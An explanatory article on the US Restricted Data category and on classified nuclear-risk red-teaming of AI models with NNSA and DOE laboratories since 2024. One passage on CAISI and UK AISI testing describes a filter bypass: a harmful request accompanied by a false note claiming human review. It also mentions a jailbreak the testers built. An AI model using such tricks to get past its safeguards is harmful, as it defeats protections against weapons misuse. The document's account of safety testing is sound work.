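# Restricted Data and the nuclear-risk testing of AI models with US national laboratories

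## What Restricted Data is, and why it reaches AI testing

Restricted Data is the category in US law for information about nuclear weapons, the nuclear materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Congress created it in 1946, and it is still the basis of US nuclear secrecy. Since 2024 it has also concerned AI companies. Developers of large language models, including Anthropic, have let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories test what information about nuclear weapons their models can produce, partly in classified settings. The usual method is red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output.

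AI developers need the government's help because some of the facts needed to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons are secret. A company can ask its model a weapons question, but without those facts its staff cannot tell whether the answer is correct or would help anyone build a weapon. A dangerous answer and a plausible mistake may look the same to them. People with the classified knowledge to tell the difference are limited in what they may say.

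The limit also applies to comments on material that is already public. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR Part 1045, 2018) forbids anyone with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand upon the technical accuracy or classification status of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. DOE reasons that a comment can do more damage than the publication did, because it shows readers where the secret is and that it is true. DOE wrote this rule for published material, but AI testing raises the same difficulty, since a weapons scientist who nods at a model's answer has indicated to the company that the answer is right.

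Experts from neighboring fields cannot easily fill the gap. DOE publishes a booklet, *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), for officials in other agencies who write or review classified documents. It advises even these officials against making judgment calls about nuclear information, and tells them to refer any document in which a listed term appears in a nuclear context. DOE warns that so much about nuclear weapons is already public that people grow careless about the part that remains sensitive. It also cautions that US experts' analysis of foreign weapons programs can itself reveal Restricted Data, and that "a simple statement on the viability of the design" is enough to do so. A company's own reviewers have far less information to work with than these officials do.

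### The testers and the classification office

NNSA is a semi-autonomous agency within DOE that maintains the US stockpile of nuclear weapons and works against their spread. The U.S. Code names Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore as national security laboratories, and contractors run all three for NNSA. Scientists there design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so they can judge whether a model's physics is correct.

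DOE's Office of Classification decides whether information is secret. It is outside NNSA, within DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, so an NNSA scientist who finds a model's answer alarming does not determine whether that answer is classified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Director of the Office of Classification determines whether nuclear-related information is Restricted Data and how sensitive it is. The Director also issues classification guides, which list by topic what information is classified, and at what level and category. The head of the parent office decides what DOE can declassify.

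### The statutory definition

Congress defined Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The text now stands at 42 U.S.C. 2014(y), in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for atomic energy law, and takes in "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- "the production of special nuclear material", a term that covers plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any further material the government adds by formal determination;
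- "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy".

The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. DOE repeats the definition almost word for word in its regulation at 10 CFR 1045.30.

Some of these words have broader meanings here than in ordinary speech. "Design" includes drawings, specifications and the research and development data behind them, and Congress counted theoretical analysis as research and development. A calculation can therefore be weapon design data even if nobody has built anything from it. Quist notes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the word was new in 1954; the 1946 Act had mentioned only manufacture and utilization. "Atomic weapon" includes prototypes and test devices, but not a separable means of delivery such as a missile. Because Congress defined atomic energy to include all energy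 released in nuclear transformation, the Department of Energy holds that information on improvised nuclear devices and on weapons that scatter radioactive material could also be Restricted Data. The United States has never built such devices, but it has studied at length how others might use them against it.

The definition of Restricted Data does not mention an author, owner or marking, so it can cover an unstamped document or a sentence that no government employee wrote. The category therefore matters to a company whose product generates text. Private origin alone does not put a model's answer outside the definition, although whether such an answer meets it is a harder question.

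Read literally, the third subject would make every account of a nuclear power station secret. A duty to declassify prevents this. In section 2162 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress ordered the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body then in charge, to release whatever it could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The statute still refers to the Commission, but Congress broke it up in 1974, and its classification powers passed to the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977. DOE has now declassified all information on the design and operation of commercial, test and research reactors, while much about naval reactors remains secret. A model that explains how a power station works is therefore giving out public information. Decades of such decisions have set the boundary between public and secret information, and someone who does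 not know them cannot reliably guess where it lies.

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data, but many of the procedures for handling it come from Part 1045, a regulation that DOE can change. In May 2026 DOE issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule that would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless DOE renewed it. DOE withdrew the rule on July 9 after adverse comments, as the law firm Foley & Lardner reported in *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but a companion proposal with the same aim stayed open. If Part 1045 lapsed, the definition in the Act would still apply.

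### The born-secret idea

Under the "born secret" doctrine, Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. The doctrine goes back to the first peacetime law on the atomic bomb. Senator Brien McMahon's draft of December 1945 would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. According to Quist, the two proved hard to separate, and news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada early in 1946 strengthened the case for tight control. The Restricted Data provision entered the bill in committee that April, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *Liminal 1946* (2013), and President Truman signed the Act on August 1. Congress defined a category of information, controlled it and provided for its "declassification", but never wrote that the information is secret at birth. Quist infers from these provisions that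 everything in the category starts out classified without any official having to act. Wellerstein, in a passage that Physics World quotes, writes only that the statute was "open to the interpretation" that weapons information is born secret. The government has tested its power over an unwilling private party in court only once, against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, and it dropped that case. A review published by the Federation of American Scientists calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

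### The neighboring categories

Most US government secrets are National Security Information (NSI), not Restricted Data. Officials classify NSI under a presidential executive order, currently Executive Order 13526. Unlike Restricted Data, NSI becomes classified only when an authorized official decides that it should be. Restricted Data is governed by a statute, which has "greater applicability" than an executive order because it applies to all citizens, according to a history from DOE's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information.

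Three further categories come from the Atomic Energy Act, and one of them is not classified at all.

| Category | Legal source | Who decides | Automatic declassification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data (RD) | Atomic Energy Act | DOE | Never |
| Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) | Atomic Energy Act, section 142(d) | DOE and the Department of Defense, jointly | Never |
| Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information (TFNI) | Atomic Energy Act, section 142(e) | DOE and the Director of National Intelligence, jointly | Never |
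| National Security Information (NSI) | Executive Order 13526 | An official with authority to classify | Yes, at a set date or event, unless exempted |
| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) | Atomic Energy Act, section 148 | DOE | Does not apply, as it is unclassified |

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where they are and how many exist. The Department of Energy traces the category to a staffing problem. Under the 1946 Act, soldiers who only stored or handled weapons needed the same clearance as the people who designed them, and troops rotated too quickly for the background investigations to keep up. In 1954 Congress let the two departments move such information into a category that the armed forces could protect by their ordinary methods.

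TFNI solves a similar problem for intelligence agencies, which collect information on other countries' nuclear programs and could not easily work with it if it were Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an evaluation of foreign information that draws on US Restricted Data does not count as TFNI unless officials specifically transfer the evaluation too. The statutory provisions behind FRD and TFNI date from 1954. According to Quist, Congress added the provision for UCNI in 1981, at DOE's request, so that the department could restrict the spread of some nuclear information that does not qualify for classification.

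If DOE refuses a request to declassify NSI, the requester can take the refusal to an interagency appeals panel, but for Restricted Data, the Code of Federal Regulations makes DOE's own decision on appeal final within the executive branch.

### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

All classified information has a category and a level. The category identifies the legal authority that makes it secret, and the level reflects how much harm disclosure could do. The Code of Federal Regulations sets three levels for Restricted Data. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", Secret if the likely result is serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the information is vital and the damage would be exceptionally grave. The Confidential test uses the same phrase as the statute's test for declassification,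 so in principle information whose release would pose no undue risk should be removed from the Restricted Data category.

A clearance is the government's finding that a person may have access to certain classified information. The Department of Energy grants two kinds, called Q and L. According to its table of access rights, a Q clearance gives access to all three levels of both Restricted Data and NSI. An L clearance gives access to NSI up to Secret, but to Restricted Data only at Confidential. Someone with an L clearance may therefore read a Secret document if it is NSI but not if it is Restricted Data. Military personnel and others in the Department of Defense can get access to Restricted Data with a final Secret or Top Secret clearance if they also have authorization for what that department calls Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information. For people outside that department, the table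 lists only the Q clearance as giving access to Secret or Top Secret Restricted Data.

A clearance alone does not entitle its holder to see Restricted Data. The holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that the job requires the particular information. Quist finds this principle in the wartime bomb project, where the Army allowed each worker only what was necessary "to execute his function", and civilian science administrators had imposed a similar rule even earlier. The principle also covers unclassified nuclear information. Under DOE's rule on UCNI, which FindLaw reproduces, an authorized individual must determine that a person needs specific information for official duties or other government-authorized work. An AI company's employee who obtained a Q clearance to help with one test would not gain a right to read about weapon design in general, and a cleared laboratory scientist could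 not brief that employee out of courtesy.

If a company or agency publicly describes an AI test in a "Top Secret environment", readers learn the classification level but not the category. Top Secret information exists in all four classified categories, so a Top Secret computer system might hold intelligence about a foreign nuclear program, protected as NSI or TFNI, and no Restricted Data. Restricted Data also exists at the Secret and Confidential levels, so a test on a less protected system could involve weapon design information.

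Official markings also treat level and category separately. On the front page of a document that contains Restricted Data, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the banner to show the level but makes the category optional there, and a separate warning notice identifies the document as Restricted Data. A computer system's level sets the most sensitive material the system may hold, but testers may have put nothing that sensitive on it. An outsider therefore needs a statement about the category to know whether a test involved Restricted Data. Knowing that all the testers held Q clearances would not be proof, because a Q clearance also gives access to NSI.

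## The nuclear tests run with government laboratories since 2024

In the earliest publicly known test, NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, in April 2024. Axios reported the pilot that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA wanted to find out whether people could misuse the model to help them develop weapons. Its testers worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had run in such a setting before. The company used an existing partnership with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well.

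Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about five months before the report. NNSA was therefore testing a model that the public could already use, and the model's release did not depend on those tests.

Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found because the testing was sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. In August 2025, it publicly offered the rest of the industry the method behind a safeguard, but not the red-teaming results.

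### How the Anthropic tests worked

Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, described the arrangement to WIRED in remarks that also appear in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*. Anthropic first placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment for NNSA. The agency has since tested successive Claude models in its own secure cloud and sent Anthropic feedback. Favaro called only the first deployment "Top Secret", so the classification level of the later system is unclear.

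In August 2025 Anthropic said that NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude before they began building safeguards together. NNSA used what it learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are topics and details that suggest a conversation may be about weapons development. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags such conversations. It credited DOE's national laboratories with helping to build the classifier, but it attributed the red-teaming to NNSA staff and named no laboratory. It is therefore unclear whether weapons scientists from any of the laboratories questioned the model, and if so, which laboratories they came from.

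A developer may see very little once its model is inside a classified system. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that after Anthropic supplies a model for Defense Department systems, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or view what users type into it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Her findings do not cover NNSA's system, but if that system worked the same way, Anthropic's staff did not see the testers' questions and learned only what NNSA told them about Claude's answers.

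According to the same ruling, Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance from the Defense Department after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allows the company to support classified projects, so some employees may have been able to receive classified feedback. The clearance alone does not show that any of them could receive Restricted Data.

Accounts of the partnership's purpose also differ. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described it as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, which would mainly benefit government users. Anthropic wrote that the purpose was to assess its models for nuclear proliferation risks, which arise mostly among the general public. Placing Claude on a classified system could serve both aims, but a model that is safe for cleared officials may still be unsafe for the public.

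### Nuclear risk in system cards

Developers usually describe their tests of a new model in a system card. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published a month after news of NNSA's pilot, contains one of the more detailed published accounts of a nuclear evaluation. OpenAI stated in the card that it had not used or accessed any US classified information or restricted data.

OpenAI recruited nine experts on radiological and nuclear topics, screened for experience in industry and government, to test a version of o1 that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. After training on the company's four-step risk scale, which runs from Low to Critical, the experts held 42 conversations with the model and judged how much it could help someone create a weapon. Additional experts reviewed the four conversations first rated High or above and lowered all four ratings. The final ratings were Low for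 32 conversations and Medium for 10. The version of o1 with safeguards refused all the Medium and High prompts, and OpenAI gave it an overall rating of Low.

OpenAI also gave o1 two sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing subjects relevant to nonproliferation. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert knowledge, including practical knowledge that people seldom write down. The model scored 70 percent on this second set. OpenAI described the material in that set as unclassified but potentially sensitive.

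OpenAI concluded from this evidence that o1, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully assist in developing radiological or nuclear weapons. It added that it could not properly assess certain steps in weapons development without classified information, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with DOE. The tests could show that o1 knew a good deal of nuclear engineering and that experts working from open information found little dangerous help in its answers, but not how someone with classified knowledge would judge those answers.

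NNSA's staff could make that comparison, but Anthropic withheld the figures from their pilot. Readers can therefore see how many conversations OpenAI's experts rated Medium, but not the corresponding results from NNSA's better-informed testers.

Anthropic's system cards vary in how they cover nuclear risk. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a separate section on radiological and nuclear risks. That section is at most about a page long, because the biology section starts on the next page. In June 2026 Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Its summary of risk findings covers autonomous behavior and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear weapons. For biology, the card includes test scores, accounts of trials with experts and the names of outside partners.

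Anthropic released Fable 5 with several new classifiers, and the subjects it listed for them do not include nuclear weapons either. These classifiers were added to its standard safeguards, so the list does not mean that Anthropic had dropped the nuclear classifier. The summary gives outsiders no nuclear result for what was then Anthropic's most capable model, but this does not show that NNSA had stopped testing.

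### OpenAI, Los Alamos and other developers

OpenAI soon began working more closely with the weapons laboratories, though mainly as a supplier. In January 2025 it agreed to provide models for Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network, where its researchers would share the machine with those from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado was on that network and running o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, for national security research.

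OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* states that the partnership would support the laboratories' nuclear security program. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would selectively review the proposed uses and advise on AI safety. OpenAI also mentioned earlier work with Los Alamos on the risks of advanced models. That work concerned biological risk and involved wet labs, where scientists handle chemicals and biological samples. Los Alamos mentioned earlier projects on AI safety and on the reasoning abilities of o1.

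OpenAI wrote in the o1 card in December 2024 that it had no access to classified information for its evaluations. By August 2025, its o3 model was running on a classified network used by the people best able to judge its answers. Running o3 for research is not the evaluation that OpenAI had said was needed, because a weapons scientist uses the model to get correct and complete answers, while a red-teamer tests whether an outsider could get such answers from the public version with its safeguards in place. OpenAI's partnership made a classified nuclear-risk test easier to arrange, but it is not evidence that one took place.

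Other developers' defense work likewise does not show whether DOE has tested the models involved for nuclear risk, because it concerns military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic agreements worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Scale AI, a data and software company, has built a model for the defense sector from Meta's Llama. Models from Google, Microsoft, xAI or Meta could have been tested for nuclear risk without public notice, since NNSA had worked with Anthropic for seven months before the news came out.

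Anthropic promised in August 2025 to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building the most capable models. The forum took up the subject in January 2026. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) argues that physical barriers and long-established security rules already reduce the nuclear risks from AI substantially, more so than in biology or cybersecurity, but that it is still essential to assess those risks early. The paper was meant as a foundation for "future collaboration" between AI developers and nuclear security specialists, which suggests that the industry as a whole had not yet copied Anthropic's arrangement with NNSA.

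### The interruption of 2026

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's relationship with DOE appeared to be growing. In November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up scientific research with AI. Anthropic then announced a multi-year partnership with DOE under the program, covering energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. Anthropic listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department, but the partnership's three areas did not include testing models for nuclear risk.

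Relations broke down over a different matter when Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the technology.

NNSA soon went beyond a review. According to a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the agency told its teams in early March to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The orders suggest that NNSA and Anthropic had work in progress, but the ruling does not identify that work, so NNSA may have halted the red-teaming, some other project, or both.

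The pause soon lost its legal force. On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that restored the situation that existed before Trump's order. On August 27, she ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that DOE had acted without legal authority when it carried out the order. But she left agencies free to end their dealings with the company by lawful means. NNSA could therefore resume the tests but was not required to, and it is not publicly known whether it did.

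By the middle of the year, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic in classified settings. In June a US official confirmed that one of the company's Mythos models had found weaknesses in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Lin noted in August that the government was still discussing uses of Mythos in various sensitive contexts. This makes a return to nuclear-risk testing more plausible, but the reported tests were about cybersecurity, so we can't conclude anything definite about NNSA from them.

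### Who ordered the government to test

NNSA's work with Anthropic began as a voluntary partnership, six months before the White House told the agency to build up nuclear-risk testing of AI models. In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a Commerce Department body, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for testing new models for national security risks before release.

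That October, President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* directed DOE to seek, within 120 days, to develop a way of testing AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. DOE was to act mainly through NNSA and coordinate closely with AISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for signals intelligence. The plan included automated tests that officials would update regularly, an interface through which people could red-team a model, and the technical and legal means to transfer models into the testing system quickly and securely.

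Biden wanted infrastructure for both classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data and relevant classified threat information". This is the clearest public evidence that the government intended to bring Restricted Data into AI testing, but it shows only the intention. Biden ordered DOE to "seek to develop" a capability, and the 120-day deadline passed in February 2025, a month after he left office. A later president can withdraw such a memorandum without Congress, and it is uncertain whether this one still binds DOE.

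The Trump administration kept AISI but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI and its British counterpart attacked the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the filters, models with no safeguards, and direct access to the scores that the filters assigned. The testers found, for example, that a harmful request could get past the filter if it included a false note saying that humans had reviewed it. They also built a jailbreak, a technique for defeating a model's safeguards, that led Anthropic to restructure its defenses.

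Finding such a gap requires skill with language models but no secret knowledge of weapons. CAISI's tests therefore cannot replace NNSA's judgment of the answers that get through, but a weakness CAISI finds in a filter could also matter for nuclear topics.

The newest mandate is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. Under it, developers can voluntarily let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Mingyan Liu explains the procedure in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A small group of national security officials develops a classified benchmark for a model's cyber capabilities. Models that reach a secret threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government then asks participating developers for early access to them. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides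 which models meet it. Liu criticizes this arrangement because no outside expert can catch a mistake.

As Liu describes the order, a model with modest cyber skills could fall below the threshold no matter how much it knew about nuclear weapons. The Associated Press describes the purpose more broadly, as vetting the national security risks of advanced AI, so officials might well ask nuclear questions once they have access. But the NSA director, not DOE, chooses the models. In August 2026, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that NSA was taking a key role in the program and that its deputy director had not named the participating companies.

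Government access is sometimes less voluntary than the order suggests. Ten days after signing it, the administration required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers in response. The directive did not create a nuclear test or give DOE a role in one.

Executive Order 14409 was still the current framework when Liu wrote in October 2026, and CAISI continues the work of the old institute. Of these measures, only Biden's memorandum clearly assigned nuclear testing to DOE. NNSA can still arrange tests with a willing developer, as it did in April 2024, but either side can end the arrangement, and the events of March 2026 showed that it can end for reasons unrelated to nuclear risk.

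### The laboratories' own AI, and the Restricted Data cloud

The national laboratories also use AI heavily, and reports about this use are easy to mistake for reports about testing. By early 2026 Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In June 2026 NNSA presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle it had developed with the help of AI, high-performance computing and 3D printing, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* (2026). Neither case was a test of what a member of the public could learn from a model.

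On June 30, 2026, NNSA announced that it had set up a cloud with AWS for information at the Secret/Restricted Data level (NNSA 2026). The announcement is especially easy to misread because it explicitly mentions Restricted Data. The cloud was the first with "enterprise authorization" for such material, which means that laboratories, plants and other sites across the nuclear weapons complex can share the cloud. NNSA listed product development, digital engineering, simulation and data analysis among its uses, and plans to run its first Genesis Mission projects there.

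The announcement shows that a shared cloud system can now lawfully hold Secret Restricted Data, but not that Claude or any other commercial model is undergoing tests there. Although AWS also helped prepare Claude for the 2024 tests, all the uses NNSA listed for the new cloud are its own work, and NNSA did not mention testing developers' models.

NNSA claimed the first authorization for a cloud that serves the whole enterprise. Earlier and smaller systems may have had permission to hold Restricted Data, so the claim does not establish what happened in 2024 either. The announcement gives both a classification level and a category, whereas Anthropic gave only the level, Top Secret, for the 2024 environment.

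### What remains unknown

NNSA and Anthropic have not disclosed how many people took part in the tests, what they asked, or how they decided that an answer was dangerous. Favaro's phrase "successive Claude models" implies that testing continued beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet but does not identify the later models. It is also unclear whether Anthropic shared the pilot's findings with other laboratories as it had planned.

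The largest unknown is whether anyone marked a result as Restricted Data. This seems possible because NNSA's experts know weapon design information, Biden's memorandum provided for tests that used Restricted Data, and Anthropic wrote that NNSA "needed to keep certain information classified". But the information Anthropic referred to could have been intelligence about foreign programs or terrorist groups, which officials may protect as National Security Information. It could also have been the testers' reference material and not the model's answers.

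Anthropic wrote that NNSA had prepared the risk indicators at a classification level that allowed it to share them with the company's team. This suggests that NNSA controlled the sensitivity of what it shared, but it does not show how NNSA classified the material it kept. The only public details about classification are the words "Top Secret" and a statement that some of the information was classified.

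## How information is classified as Restricted Data

When a scientist working for NNSA at a weapons laboratory establishes a fact that nobody has recorded before, DOE decides whether to classify it under the ordinary procedure in Part 1045, because the laboratory produced the information for the government. If a company had produced the same information outside any government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify it. DOE first issued the ordinary procedure in 1997 and rewrote it in 2018. The 2018 version, with small amendments, was still in force in July 2026.

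The Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes information, meaning the fact itself, from matter, meaning any object or file that contains it, such as a report, an email or a saved conversation with a model. Only the Director of DOE's Office of Classification can make an initial determination, which is the decision on whether new information is Restricted Data. An RD Derivative Classifier, who is trained to use existing classification guidance, then applies such decisions to particular documents and files.

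### How the Director decides

Information can be classified as Restricted Data only if it falls within the statutory definition and there are reasonable grounds to expect that its unauthorized release would cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".

The second condition makes the born-secret doctrine less strict. DOE presumes that X is Restricted Data as soon as it falls within the definition, so the scientist has to protect it immediately. But the Director may later find that releasing X would do too little harm to justify secrecy.

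The Director first makes sure that nobody is classifying X for a forbidden reason. Officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or an administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person or organization, or to restrain competition. They may not choose an improper classification level to limit who sees the information. They also may not use classification to withhold information that needs no protection for national security or nonproliferation, or that concerns only the environment or public or worker health and safety. The same prohibitions apply to keeping information classified.

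Most of these prohibitions concern motive. If information would embarrass a laboratory and also help a foreign weapons program, the Director may still classify it because of the weapons risk. An AI test could easily produce such information, since a model's dangerous answer might contain sensitive weapons information and also embarrass the developer, or an agency that had failed to notice the problem. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the embarrassment or the weapons risk had led to the classification. People with access to the information can judge this better, and they can formally challenge a decision they believe is improper.

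### The presumptions

The Director then considers two lists of subjects, one that DOE presumes to be Restricted Data and one that it presumes to be unclassified. The table gives only the topic headings, grouped by subject, and omits the qualifications that the regulation attaches to several of them.

| Subject | Presumed Restricted Data | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Detailed designs; vulnerabilities; logistics and operational performance | Generic weapons effects; the fact that weapons have safety features; basic facts about US tests |
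| Science and materials | Material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion | Basic science; most properties of uranium and plutonium under standard conditions |
| Nuclear material production | Details of critical steps or components | General descriptions of processes; source materials; fuel reprocessing; total inventories; types of waste |
| Reactors and fusion | Distinctive features of military reactors | Civilian power reactors, but not uranium enrichment; magnetic confinement fusion |
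| Sites and safety | None listed | Health, safety and environmental information; the simple presence of a material at a DOE site |

A single subject often includes both public and classified information. How a production process works in general is normally public, while the details of a critical step are normally classified. An employee who knows only that a document is about nuclear material production therefore learns little about whether it is classified.

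The presumptions are starting points, so a new fact can be classified even if it falls under a heading in the unclassified column. The Director may even classify new information in a subject that DOE has already declassified, unless that information has spread widely in the open literature.

When the Department of Energy (2018) rewrote the regulation, it stopped requiring a separate justification for exceptions to the presumptions. It also ended an annual report on the subject, for which it had received one request since 1997. The public can still request specific records under the Freedom of Information Act, but no longer has a regular account of how the office uses its discretion.

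### The seven criteria

The Director then evaluates X against seven criteria:

1. whether X is so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would make the classification system less credible;
2. whether publishing it would help others develop countermeasures to a US weapon or otherwise endanger that weapon;
3. whether it would hinder nonproliferation by significantly helping potential adversaries to develop or improve nuclear weapons, produce material for them, or put nuclear energy to other military use;
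4. whether it would help terrorists develop a nuclear weapon, produce nuclear material or use such material in an attack;
5. whether publishing it would harm US foreign relations;
6. whether publishing it would benefit the public, for example through public discussion, education or economic growth;
7. whether publishing it would help a government program by lowering its costs or making it more acceptable to the public.

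DOE added the terrorism criterion in 2018 "to address current concerns". Its wording is stricter than that of the older proliferation criterion, under which information counts toward secrecy if it would "significantly" help a potential adversary. The terrorism criterion sets no minimum for how much the information would help terrorists. These two criteria are the closest to what AI developers test for, which is whether a model's answers would help someone obtain a weapon.

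The first criterion concerns how widely the public knows the information, and appearing on a website is not enough to meet it. An unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify Restricted Data. If the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, the head of the Director's parent office will consider declassification, but the information stays classified unless that official approves the change. A developer that finds a sensitive-looking passage in its training data therefore cannot assume the passage is unclassified just because it came from a public source.

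The criteria are not weighted, and DOE has no formula for comparing a gain in public education with a small increase in proliferation risk. But under the regulation, if the analysis leaves "significant doubt about the need to classify the information", the Director cannot classify it. Until the Director decides, however, uncertainty about X's status is a reason to protect it.

The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), an internal order, requires the Director to get the agreement of NNSA's security chief before classifying or declassifying Restricted Data in NNSA's field. If NNSA objects to a final determination by the Director's parent office, the NNSA Administrator can take the disagreement to the Deputy Secretary of Energy. An individual NNSA tester has no such power over a model's answer.

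### Applying earlier decisions to documents

Most documents never require the Director's attention because DOE has already decided the status of the information in them and recorded those decisions in classification guides. For example, a guide entry might state that property P of component Q is Secret Restricted Data. The Department of Energy (2022) reported that it maintained 128 guides, 88 of which contained a total of 3,374 topics on National Security Information. That total excludes topics on Restricted Data.

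When the scientist later writes a report that mentions X, an RD Derivative Classifier looks for an entry that covers it. The classifier may use a guide, a classification bulletin or a source document whose passages are individually marked with their classification. The classifier must have expertise in the subject and receive training every two years. Agencies appoint most classifiers in writing, by name or position, though the Defense Department's military and federal civilian employees do not need such an appointment. Contractors' employees can also be classifiers. The finished document must identify the classifier and the guidance used, so that others can trace the decision.

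Classifiers have more authority to raise a document's classification than to lower or remove it. They can classify a new document or raise its level based on a marked source document, but they need a guide or bulletin to lower the level. They can declassify information only if DOE or, for some military information, the Defense Department has given them that authority. Mistaken markings can therefore spread from one document to the next more easily than corrections can.

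Someone who misclassifies information through a knowing, willful or negligent breach of the rules faces sanctions ranging from a reprimand to criminal penalties. The 2014 order protects classifiers from penalties for mistakes if they acted within their authority and interpreted the guidance reasonably.

Before 2018, people with access to a document had to send it for review if they believed it might contain Restricted Data. DOE dropped this condition because such beliefs "may be unreliable", and it now requires a classifier to review anything that potentially contains Restricted Data. UCOR, a DOE contractor, applies the requirement broadly in *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, under which staff must submit every new document in any area for which DOE has written classification guidance, even if the information in it is unclassified.

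A group writing a document can share unreviewed drafts among its members as "working papers" if it marks and protects them at the highest classification level and category they might contain. A classifier must review a draft before it leaves the group or enters a permanent file, or if the group keeps it for more than 180 days without changing it. Testers who record a model's answers could treat their notes as working papers, but they could not send them to the model's developer before a review.

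The 2014 order also requires officials to identify suitable guidance, or approve the use of source documents, for any work in a classified subject area that may generate classified documents. This applies even when DOE does not fund the work. A laboratory that agreed to test a company's model on weapons questions would therefore need to decide which guidance its classifiers would use. It is not publicly known which guides, if any, NNSA used in its tests of Claude.

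### When no guide fits

Because X is new, the first classifier to see it may find no entry that covers it. The classifier cannot decide by personal judgment, however expert, and must contact the agency's RD Management Official, who oversees the agency's handling of Restricted Data and may know of other guidance. If that official finds no guidance either, the document goes to the Director.

The Director has 30 days to check whether existing guidance classifies the information. If it does, the Director sends that guidance to the agency. Otherwise, the Director makes an initial determination and must report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. DOE then adds the decision to its guides where appropriate, so that classifiers can handle later documents on the same subject themselves.

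Until the Director decides, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret Restricted Data. Before 2018 the minimum was Confidential, but DOE raised it because most Restricted Data is Secret. A colleague with only an L clearance could have read the document under the old rule but must now wait for the Director's decision.

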